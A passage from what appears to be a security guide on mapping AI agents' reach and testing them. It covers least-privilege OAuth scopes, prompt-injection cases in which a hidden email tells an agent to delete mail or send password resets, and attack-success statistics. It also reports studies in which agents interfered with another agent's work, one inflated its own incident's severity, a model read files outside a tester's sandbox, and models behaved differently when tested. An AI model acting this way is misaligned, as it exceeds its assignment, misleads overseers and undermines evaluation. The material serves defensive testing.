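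Step 5 is ordinary code, so an injected instruction can't cause it to make an exception. As with Anthropic's proxy, the agent never handles the real credentials. Those credentials may still allow far more than the session does, so if an attacker could break into MiniScope's store, an analyst should count everything they allow.

### A mail and calendar task

Suppose the furniture shop's support worker tells her agent, "Find the delivery company's latest email, put the delivery in my calendar and reply to confirm." The agent plans four calls: list messages, read a message, add an event and send a message. The table shows a simplified version of Google's scopes.

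| Scope | Methods it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | List and read messages | 2 |
| gmail.send | Send messages | 1 |
| gmail.modify | List, read, send and trash messages | 4 |
| Full mailbox | The same four, and delete messages permanently | 5 |
| calendar.events.readonly | List events | 1 |
| calendar.events | List, add and delete events | 3 |
| Full calendar | The same three, and share the calendar | 4 |

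For mail, gmail.readonly and gmail.send have a combined weight of 3, which is less than gmail.modify at 4 or the full mailbox at 5. For the calendar, calendar.events has a weight of 3 and the full calendar has a weight of 4. The solver picks the three narrower scopes, which total 6. With these, the agent can't trash mail, which it could do with the gmail.modify scope that the shop's developers chose. It can still delete events, because every scope in the table that permits adding them also permits deleting them.

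Suppose the delivery company's email contains a hidden instruction to delete the message permanently after replying. If the agent adds this to its plan, MiniScope has to request the full mailbox scope from the worker. She asked only for a reply, so she has a chance to notice and refuse. Zhu and colleagues use a similar attack to show what MiniScope can stop. But if the hidden instruction is to send a password-reset message to a stranger, the plan needs no new scope and MiniScope allows it. The paper acknowledges that MiniScope doesn't protect against misuse within the scopes the user has granted.

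The solver finds the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs, which may be more than the user's request needs. A hijacked agent writes the plan, so it can obtain a broader scope unless the user notices.

The number of methods a scope permits is also a poor measure of blast radius. Google Calendar's scope for reading public events permits more methods than its general scope for reading events, so MiniScope ranks the public one as more sensitive, even though it exposes less. An agent that only needed public events could therefore get access to private ones.

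Another problem is that the solver adds up the number of methods each selected scope permits, so it counts a method twice if two scopes permit it. Suppose one scope permits listing, reading and labelling mail, another permits listing, reading and sending, and a third permits all four methods and deletion. For a task that labels and sends, the first two scopes total 3 + 3 = 6, while the third totals 5, so the solver picks the third, which unnecessarily lets the agent delete mail. According to the paper, developers can substitute a different measure, and one that weighted deletion heavily would avoid this.

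### What the evaluation found

The researchers tested MiniScope on ten applications with 32 to 247 methods each, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. A language model wrote 2,608 requests, ranging from single calls to tasks across several applications. The researchers compared MiniScope with an agent with no permission checks, one that asked the user about each method, and one that had a language model choose the scopes.

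GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same scopes as MiniScope for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. Where the models chose differently, some choices left out a permission the task needed and others granted too much. On average, GPT-5's choices permitted 3–12% more methods than MiniScope's, depending on the type of task, while Qwen3-30B's permitted 28–119% more. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. The comparison also treated MiniScope's answers as correct, so no model could score better than MiniScope.

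The researchers then examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their advertised tools needed.

| Connector | Methods its scopes allowed | Methods the smallest sufficient scopes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
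| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only read functions, but their scopes also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's extra Drive scope was optional. These findings are from 2025, so an analyst should check the current scopes. The method is easy to repeat and needs no access to the model.

MiniScope added little delay. On tasks across several applications, the agent without checks took 4.91 seconds, the agent with MiniScope took 5.23, and the agent that used GPT-5 to choose scopes took 20.50 and cost about six cents more per request. These times exclude the wait for the user to answer a prompt.

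The researchers simulated three months of Gmail use, about 500 requests, to estimate how often users would see prompts. They report that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. A simulated security-conscious user answered about a quarter as many prompts as with the agent that asked about each method. A user who always picked "always allow" saw only a few prompts at the start, but the agent then kept every scope it had needed.

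The evaluation measured permissions, delay and prompts, but it involved no real users and ran no prompt injections against MiniScope. It therefore doesn't show whether people would refuse a suspicious request. The high approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding agent suggests that many wouldn't. The researchers also left multi-agent systems and browser or desktop agents for future work.

### When the narrowest scope is still too broad

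The support worker's agent needed to send one reply to one company. EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* lists gmail.send as the scope for an app that only sends mail, and Google describes it as permission to "Send email on your behalf", with no limit on the recipient. Adding other scopes can only add permissions, so any set of Gmail scopes that lets the agent send the reply also lets it email anyone else. MiniScope can only choose from the permissions a service offers, just as Crane couldn't create a Railway token that managed only domains.

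Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists the Gmail scopes for reading, modifying and composing mail in Google's strictest category, but gmail.send is in a less strict one. The less strict category is reasonable for an app that can only send mail, but not for an agent that can also read the mailbox. MiniScope's cost doesn't reflect this difference either, because it adds up the scopes without accounting for what they allow together.

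The shop could restrict recipients in other ways, such as a mail-server rule or a tool that only replies to the sender of a message. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending MiniScope to check the values in each call, so that an agent could post to one Slack channel but not others. They left these checks out by default because they expect people to approve very detailed prompts without reading them.

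### What Rich Authorization Requests would add

OAuth already has a more precise alternative to scopes. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines an `authorization_details` field, in which an app describes the access it wants. In the main example, the app requests permission to pay €123.50 to Merchant A at a particular bank account. The authorization server shows these details to the user, and both the server and the payment service enforce them.

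A mail service could offer something similar. This request is invented:

```
{
  "type": "send_email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "bookings@delivery.example",
  "max_messages": 1
}
```

With a token limited in this way, the mail service would refuse to send a password-reset message to a stranger, even if an attacker stole the token and called the service directly. The credential reach would be one message to one address. The agent could still put private information in that message, so this control is much weaker if the attacker can read the delivery company's mail.

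The mail service would have to define and enforce this type of request, because the standard supplies only the general format. Developers also need to write the requests carefully because, as in a token exchange, a single object covers every combination of what it lists. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos should therefore send two objects.

These requests would also be harder for MiniScope to rank by breadth. It can compare two scopes by checking whether one permits all the other's methods, but Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two detailed requests, because each service decides what the fields mean. The standard also doesn't include a machine-readable description of the request types. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes one, which would help software write valid requests, but MiniScope would still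 need each service's rules for which request is broader.

### Where narrow permissions work

Narrow permissions can stop many harmful actions after a model has followed a malicious instruction. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) recorded the requests that models made after reading such instructions, then replayed each one unchanged with a broad token and with tokens limited to the task. Any difference in the results therefore came from the permissions, not from the model choosing differently.

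The test used five small open models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, 1,649 of these succeeded and the rest failed for other reasons. With the limited tokens, none succeeded, and the services still accepted every request the tasks allowed.

Hagverdiyev notes that a working permission check should produce zero. The result also depends on having the right scopes, which people wrote in advance for each scenario. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and its narrow permissions allowed this because they didn't limit the number of payments.

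### Permitted actions outside the assignment

Agents can also misuse permissions without being hijacked. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave two copies of a model separate software releases to finish before a deadline, using a shared pool of machines. Each copy had written instructions identifying its own release, but its role also allowed it to cancel or restart the other's work.

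Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other agent, whether its options included interfering with the other's release, and whether those options stated the benefit of interfering. The permissions stayed the same throughout. Each figure below is the number of runs out of 52 in which an agent interfered.

| Reward | Interference among the options? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
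|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes, benefit not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes, benefit stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes, benefit not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes, benefit stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tool for interfering even when interfering wasn't a listed option, so their blast radius was the same in every row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless went from never interfering to interfering every time. An analyst can't infer safe permissions from a record of safe behaviour, because a change to the listed options or the reward might change the behaviour.

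Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 runs across this test and a similar one. They mostly cited harm and fairness as their reasons, and less often whose work it was. The individual tests had only 10 or 20 runs per model, and Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so these results don't justify giving either model broad permissions.

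In the similar test, each agent had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and both needed the same escalation slot. Some runs added a defence, either a fixed rule that refused any action on the other agent's work or a second model that judged each action beforehand. In 29 of 120 runs without a defence, an agent missed a deadline it could have met because of the other's actions. With either defence, this happened in 1 of 240 runs.

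In that one run, the agent took the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which it had permission to edit. It never touched the other agent's incident. Neither defence checked whether the severity was accurate. Enforcing the assignments removed almost all the harm in this test, but a company would need a separate check on what agents report about their own work.

Kanchi argues that organisations can't realistically issue new permissions for every task. But the fixed rule did much the same by checking each action against a written assignment, and MiniScope grants scopes for a single session. The harder problem may be keeping the assignments accurate when they change every hour.

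### How permitted actions add up

When the support worker's agent forwards a password-reset message to a stranger, its scopes permit both reading and sending, so a guard that checks each call separately against those scopes would allow both.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which small disclosures added up. A calendar agent could share some information, but the total had to stay within a limit the user had agreed to. Without a guard, an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every breach and blocked none of the harmless runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

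Some leaks don't show up even in the full record of a run. Suppose an assistant is allowed to tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why she is busy. It offers 10 o'clock when her other appointment is an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock when it is a confidential job interview, although she is free at both times in both cases. A colleague who knows the pattern can learn about the interview, even though each offer looks harmless by itself.

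The rule requires two runs with the same free times to produce the same offer. A single run can't break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. A guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore approve every run and miss every leak of this kind. Pandey and colleagues prove this for any such guard, however capable the model behind it.

They also showed the example to nine language models. When the models judged each action separately, eight approved everything in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in three. When the models could compare the two runs, eight caught the leak every time and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

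A company can avoid this leak by not giving the agent access to the reason. Google Calendar has scopes that cover only free and busy times, and an agent with just one of those would never learn about the interview. MiniScope could select such a scope, but only if the agent planned to request free times and not the full list of events.

### What companies say they do

Surveys suggest that many companies give agents authority faster than they limit it. In one from October 2026, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that the survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that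 they worked in ten markets and that Illumio sponsored the survey. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits from concern about agents' access.

The companies in the 70% figure have dropped human approval for only some decisions. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that only 13% of organisations ran fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. The two results are compatible, since a company in the 53% could easily have reclassified some riskier tasks as low-risk over the past year.

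In Illumio's survey, 69% said that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% of companies believed that their agents don't have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforced this. Cequence sells security for agents, and all these figures are self-reported. Nobody checked them against the companies' actual tokens.

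Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." MiniScope avoids this delay by starting every agent with no permissions, so somebody has to approve each scope before the agent can use it.

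## How an agent's reach sets the depth of testing

A company with 40 agents can't test them all equally hard, so it has to decide where to focus. For an agent that can only read the shop's opening hours, testers need to do little more than confirm that it can't do anything else. They need to spend days on an agent that can issue refunds, trying to make it issue the wrong ones.

### From a map of reach to a test plan

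For each action on the map, the assessor wants to know whether the service would allow it and whether an attacker could get the model to attempt it. These need different tests. A service usually allows or blocks the same request every time, so one attempt is enough until somebody changes the settings. A model may ignore a malicious email once and obey the same email the next time, so one failed attack is only weak evidence that the model will resist it.

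Checking permissions first makes sense. If Stripe blocks a $3,000 refund, the assessor doesn't need to know how often the model would attempt one.

If the service allows an action, the assessor attempts it end to end. Each attempt starts where a real attack would, such as with an email from a stranger, and succeeds only if a record changes or a message arrives. The test covers the full path because typing the malicious instruction straight into the agent would skip any filter on incoming mail, and stopping when the model writes the tool call would miss any limit in the tool's code. The actions can be harmless stand-ins, such as a refund on a test charge or an email to an address the company owns.

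The assessor also has to plan how far to follow a successful attack. If the agent emails out a password, the assessor can record that and stop, or log in with the password and look for more. Continuing is worthwhile if the next system could add to the harm, but not once the worst outcome is clear or if the next step would affect real systems or data.

An assessor can test credential theft without a successful injection by copying the credential to another computer and seeing what works from there. This test is most useful where the credential gives access to much more than the tool does, as with the service account that can open 50,000 records when the tool can open only 300.

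Recovery should be tested for every action marked as reversible on the map. Edits to the shop's customer records count as reversible only because of the nightly backups, and the only way to know that those work is to restore one. An undo period like Railway's should also be tested, through both the API and the dashboard.

### What AIVSS measures

OWASP publishes a scoring system for flaws in AI agents called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts from the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, and adds an amount for the agent's powers:

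AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × *M*

AARS is the added amount. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if the company has weak defences or none, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong ones. The defaults are 0.97 for *T* and 1 for *M*.

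Suppose an assessor finds that hidden text in an incoming message can change what two of the shop's agents do next. One is the support agent, and the other is a simpler agent that answers questions from the public returns policy. Suppose also that the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 in both agents.

| Factor | Returns-policy agent | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0 | 1 |
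| Breadth and privilege of tools | 0 | 1 |
| Natural language controls its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Changes identity while running | 0 | 0.5 |
| Context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, at 0.5 each | 2 | 2 |
| Works with other agents; modifies itself | 0 | 0 |
| *F* | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| AARS | 5 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 1.2 | 5 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 2.7 |
| AIVSS | 6.2 (Medium) | 7.7 (High) |

The same flaw is therefore rated Medium in one agent and High in the other. The gap would probably be wider in a real assessment, because OWASP also wants the CVSS score itself to reflect every system the hijacked agent could reach. That would give the support agent a higher starting score.

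But the factors are too coarse to replace the map. Suppose the shop gives the agent the worker's own database rights and caps refunds at Stripe. The agent's reach falls from 50,000 records to 300, and the possible daily loss falls from $160,000 to $4,000. The tools factor might fall from 1 to 0.5, but the score would still be High, at 7.4, unless the assessor also counted the changes as defences.

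The defence factor, *M*, can mislead anyone planning tests. CVSS and AARS can't add up to more than 10, so a flaw with strong defences can't score above 6.7, which is Medium, however much the agent can reach. OWASP reserves the strong rating for defences validated under realistic conditions. An assessor deciding how much to test should therefore leave *M* at 1 and lower it only after the tests.

OWASP suggests that a committee use these scores, along with its own judgement, to rate each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The rating determines how deeply the company reviews and tests the agent before release. The document doesn't specify which attacks to try or how many times.

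### The AWS matrix and the Five Eyes guidance

In November 2025, AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorted agents into four scopes, using a calendar assistant as the example.

| Scope | What the calendar assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and books it if the user approves |
| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time itself after the user asks for a meeting |
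| 4. Full agency | Learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time without anyone asking |

AWS separates agency, meaning what an agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how independently it does it, but the two rise together in the matrix. An agent that can delete a production database after a person approves is in Scope 2, and so is one that can only book meetings after approval. The shop's support agent would be in Scope 3 if the worker starts each task and in Scope 4 if it answers mail on its own, even though its credentials are the same. The version of Copilot that EchoLeak exploited would probably have been in Scope 1, because it read and answered but changed nothing.

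The matrix matches each scope with controls, such as signed approvals in Scope 2 and automatic kill switches in Scope 3. It includes very little testing beyond regular checks that the agent still behaves as intended.

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, which appears as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. One example is a purchasing agent. To avoid friction, a company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alerts go off, and the logs look normal because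 every action carries the agent's identity.

An assessor could turn this story into four tests:

1. Make the low-risk tool return malicious text and see whether the agent approves a test payment.
2. Compare the agent's present permissions with those the company reviewed at the start.
3. Change a test contract through the agent and see whether anyone receives an alert.
4. Give the logs to an investigator who doesn't know about the test and ask which actions were the attacker's.

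The agencies recommend that companies try agents in a sandbox, attack them before release, run regular penetration tests aimed at agents' behaviour, and rehearse how to detect, contain and recover from a compromise. They also advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is similar to the sorting in blast radius analysis. They don't specify the particular tests described above, how many attempts to make, or which class of action needs which test.

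Some automated testing ignores reach. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, generated 120 hostile scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk, or 840 in total. A restaurant receptionist and a stock advisory assistant got the same number. Equal treatment makes agents easy to compare, and it doesn't depend on anyone having mapped each agent's reach correctly. But the method needs only a basic description of the agent, and one for the shop's agent wouldn't mention the deployment key.

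| Scheme | What it ranks | Tests it prescribes | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | Flaws, by severity and the agent's powers | None by name; the risk class sets the depth | Not given |
| AWS matrix | Agents, mainly by independence | Almost none; it lists controls | Not given |
| Five Eyes guidance | Actions, by impact, likelihood and reversibility | Sandbox trials, red teaming, penetration tests, recovery exercises | Not given |
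| Kumar and colleagues | Nothing beforehand | Seven sets of automated attacks | 120 per set |

### How many tries are enough

An assessor's repeated tries follow the same formula as an attacker's repeated emails. With an independent chance *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attempt to exploit a weakness succeeds 1% of the time, 25 attempts have about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 attempts.

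The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate when every try fails. If the true rate were 11.3%, all 25 tries would fail only 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.113)²⁵ ≈ 0.05. So 25 failures in 25 tries are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 11%.

| Tries, all failed | Chance of having found a 1% weakness | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
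| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 25 | 22% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

For larger numbers of tries, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives almost the same answer as the last column.

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an early demonstration of the value of repeated attempts. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The researchers tried to make the agent do five things it shouldn't, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25.

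CAISI also recommended looking at each task separately, because an average mixes harmless outcomes with disastrous ones. Running a malicious script was easy to induce and very dangerous. Stealing a large amount of data worked less often, but it is harmful enough to matter even at a low success rate. Reporting success rates by action also lets an assessor compare them with the map of what the agent can reach.

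### Why real tries are not independent

If each try in that study had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost never all have failed. Later results show the same gap.

| Test | One attempt | Several attempts | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
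| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Almost 100% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6. The gap probably exists because some attacks work quickly in some situations and hardly ever in others, so repeating an ineffective attack achieves little.

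Suppose half of all attacks never work on an agent and the other half work 2% of the time, for an average success rate of 1%. An assessor who picks one attack at random and repeats it 299 times has only about a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with 95% for an assessor who picks a new attack at random each time. The 299 tries therefore need to differ from each other as much as possible.

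Attack success rates can vary widely with the setting, so a vendor's figure for coding is little help to a company whose agent reads email. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface.

A real attacker also adapts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the success rate rose from 11% for the best standard attack to 81% for the best new one. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they hadn't been written for. An assessor who used only published attacks might have reported a success rate of 11%.

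Large competitions are one way to include attackers who adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers succeeded at least once against every model, and attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too. An assessor with limited time could try those attacks first.

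Newer models are much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is one independent try, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In a broader test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

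Testing gets harder as models resist more attacks, because rarer failures take more tries to find. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% for attacks takes 2,995 failed attacks in a row, ten times as many as ruling out 1%. Standard tests also become less informative when models pass nearly all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had reached that point on common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to invent attacks. An automated attacker like this can supply enough varied attacks for hundreds of tries.

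### An illustrative plan for the support agent

The tiers below are an illustration for the invented furniture shop. No published standard sets these numbers.

| | Light | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Reading the worker's mail, her permitted files and her 300 customers' records | Editing customer records | Sending mail, issuing refunds, using a deployment key found in a file |
| End-to-end tries | 25 for each action | 100 | 299 for each action |
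| Following a success | Record it and stop | Until a record changes in a test database | To the end of the chain |
| Credential theft | Not tested | Open and edit other workers' customers with the service account | Use copied credentials from another computer |
| Recovery | Not tested | Restore the records from a backup | Time how long it takes to notice, revoke and repair |

The plan has 3 × 25 + 100 + 3 × 299 = 1,072 end-to-end tries. More than four-fifths of them go to the three actions that could do the most harm.

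Read access gets light testing because the agent reads this data all day, and an attacker gains little from it without a way to get the data out. Testers mainly need to confirm the boundary, which they can do by requesting one private personnel file with the worker's token and checking whether the file store refuses.

To test edits, the assessor emails the agent from an outside address, posing as a customer, and tries to get it to change another customer's delivery address. The assessor then restores the backup, which should match the original records exactly. The assessor should also try to delete the backup with the service account, and the attempt should fail.

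Testing whether the agent can send data covers more than its mail tool. The assessor can reuse the made-up-word test for Copilot's send channels, this time putting the word in one of the shop's private files.

The shop should revoke the real deployment key before testing starts. In the old document that held it, the assessor puts a key that opens only a test copy of the build system, then tries to get the agent to find the key and email it out. If that works, the assessor logs in with the key, publishes a changed page on the test site and checks whether anybody notices. Searching the shared files again for other live keys is more useful than another hundred injection attempts.

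For refunds, the recovery exercise can measure the loss in dollars. At the refund tool's limits, the shop can lose $20,000 an hour, so it could lose $30,000 if somebody disables the key 90 minutes after the first false refund. If Stripe enforced the daily cap, the shop would lose at most $4,000 that day, even if nobody noticed the false refunds.

Even the deep tier can't show that refunds are safe. If all 299 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, and at that rate an attacker who sends 100 malicious emails in a year has a 63% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a success rate of about 0.1%, and confirming this would take more than 2,800 failures in a row, each from a different attack as good as a real attacker's. By contrast, checking Stripe's cap takes a few requests: one above the amount limit and enough small ones to exceed the daily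 count.

### Scores that look more exact than they are

A score of 7.7 is less precise than it looks because it comes from ten judgements on a three-point scale, and small disagreements can change the outcome. With a CVSS score of 5.0 and *F* at 4.0, the AIVSS score is 6.9, which is Medium. If a colleague rates the agent's logs slightly worse and adds half a point to *F*, the score becomes 7.2, which is High, and the agent may get a much deeper test.

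OWASP accepts part of this criticism. It warns that the scores give only a rank order, that assessors shouldn't average them, and that 9.4 and 9.7 should count as equal. It also calls the 0.67 for strong defences provisional. But it treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because a boundary lies between them, and the example above shows that a single half-point can move a score across a boundary.

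The scores also cluster near the top. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, seven are rated Critical and three High. The agent's powers can add at most 0.6 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, so the formula barely separates a weak agent from a strong one when the flaw is severe. OWASP is working on decision trees to use alongside the scores, and these trees may suit this problem better.

Teams can sensibly use AIVSS to sort a long list of findings, then choose the tests from the map of what each agent can reach. Figures such as "50,000 records" and "$160,000 in eight hours" are also estimates, but a colleague can check where they came from. An agent close to the boundary between two depths of testing should get the deeper test.

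The trial counts are similarly suspect, because the 95% figure for 299 tries holds only if the tries are independent and as good as the attacker's, and neither condition is likely to be met exactly.

### Lightly tested agents as stepping stones

Testing by reach can also leave a gap, because an attacker can start with a weak agent if a company spends most of its testing effort on powerful ones. In another example from the Five Eyes guidance, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker compromises the agent's scheduling add-on, exploits old authorisation decisions that the agent never rechecks, and moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

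At the furniture shop, an agent might read public product reviews each night and save a summary in the shared files. It can write only that one document, so its own permissions would put it in the light tier. But the support agent reads the shared files, so a malicious review could reach an agent that can send mail and issue refunds.

The analyst can correct for this by tracing agents the way they trace secrets. If agent A's output reaches agent B, B's actions belong in A's blast radius, along with those of any agent that B can influence. The review agent then moves up to the deep tier.

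In a company where most agents read each other's work, this rule would put nearly all of them in the deep tier, so sorting agents into tiers would save little testing. Testing the connections between agents takes less work. The assessor plants an instruction in the review summary and checks whether the support agent acts on it, trying many versions because the result depends on the model. If the shop instead keeps the summary in a folder that the support agent can't open, one permission check is enough, and the review agent can stay in the light tier as long as that check passes.

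Light testing should still include some attacks chosen at random from the deeper tiers. The map of an agent's reach can be wrong, and an attack that unexpectedly succeeds on a supposedly harmless agent is one of the few ways to discover the error.

### When to test again

OWASP calls for a new assessment at regular reviews, after a significant change in known attacks, and after a material change to the system, such as a new tool, model or memory store. The Five Eyes example shows what happens without one, because the company never reviewed its purchasing agent's permissions again. But repeating the whole plan after every change would be wasteful, because most changes affect only some of the results.

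| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | End-to-end tries; the permission checks still hold |
| New scope, role or user rights | Permission checks, then tries for anything newly allowed |
| A shell or another tool that runs code | Credential theft tests for everything the code can read |
| New memory, or another agent's output as input | Tries that plant an instruction in one session and look for its effect in a later one |
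| New kind of attack | End-to-end tries using it, starting with the deep tier |
| A provider changes its API, default permissions or undo period | Permission checks and recovery tests for that provider |
| None for several months | The search for secrets, because people keep pasting new ones into files |

Several of these changes happen outside the company. A provider may change a default role, or a vendor may replace the model behind a product. A few automatic nightly permission checks would catch some of these changes. The shop could have a program try to open another worker's customer record and request a refund above the limit, and alert somebody if either attempt succeeds.

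### Limits on the test itself

A test of a powerful agent can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. During some cybersecurity tests in 2026, a misconfigured test environment let AI models get into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites incidents in such tests as a reason the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also reports that Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in an external tester's sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

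The assessor should therefore work out the test's blast radius before running it, using the same steps as for the agent. A test database copied from the live one may still contain real customers' addresses, and a test agent with a working mail tool could write to all of them.

For the shop, the limits might be a Stripe test account that moves no money, invented customers, a mail server that delivers only to company addresses, and a network rule that blocks everything else. Someone outside the test should be able to cut off the agent's network access and revoke its credentials without the agent's cooperation. The assessor should first try this cutoff and confirm from inside the environment that a request to an outside address fails.

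Assessors need to take particular care when following a stolen credential, because a key in an old document may belong to a supplier or customer who never agreed to a test. The assessor can usually ask the owner whether the key still works, and should have written permission before using it on anyone else's system.

These limits make the test less realistic. A test account may have narrower rights than the live one, so a few permission checks have to run on the live system, using records created for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. An agent that sees a customer called "Test User 7" and a mailbox with three messages may be more careful than it would be in normal use, so the invented customers should have plausible names, old orders and complaints about late deliveries.
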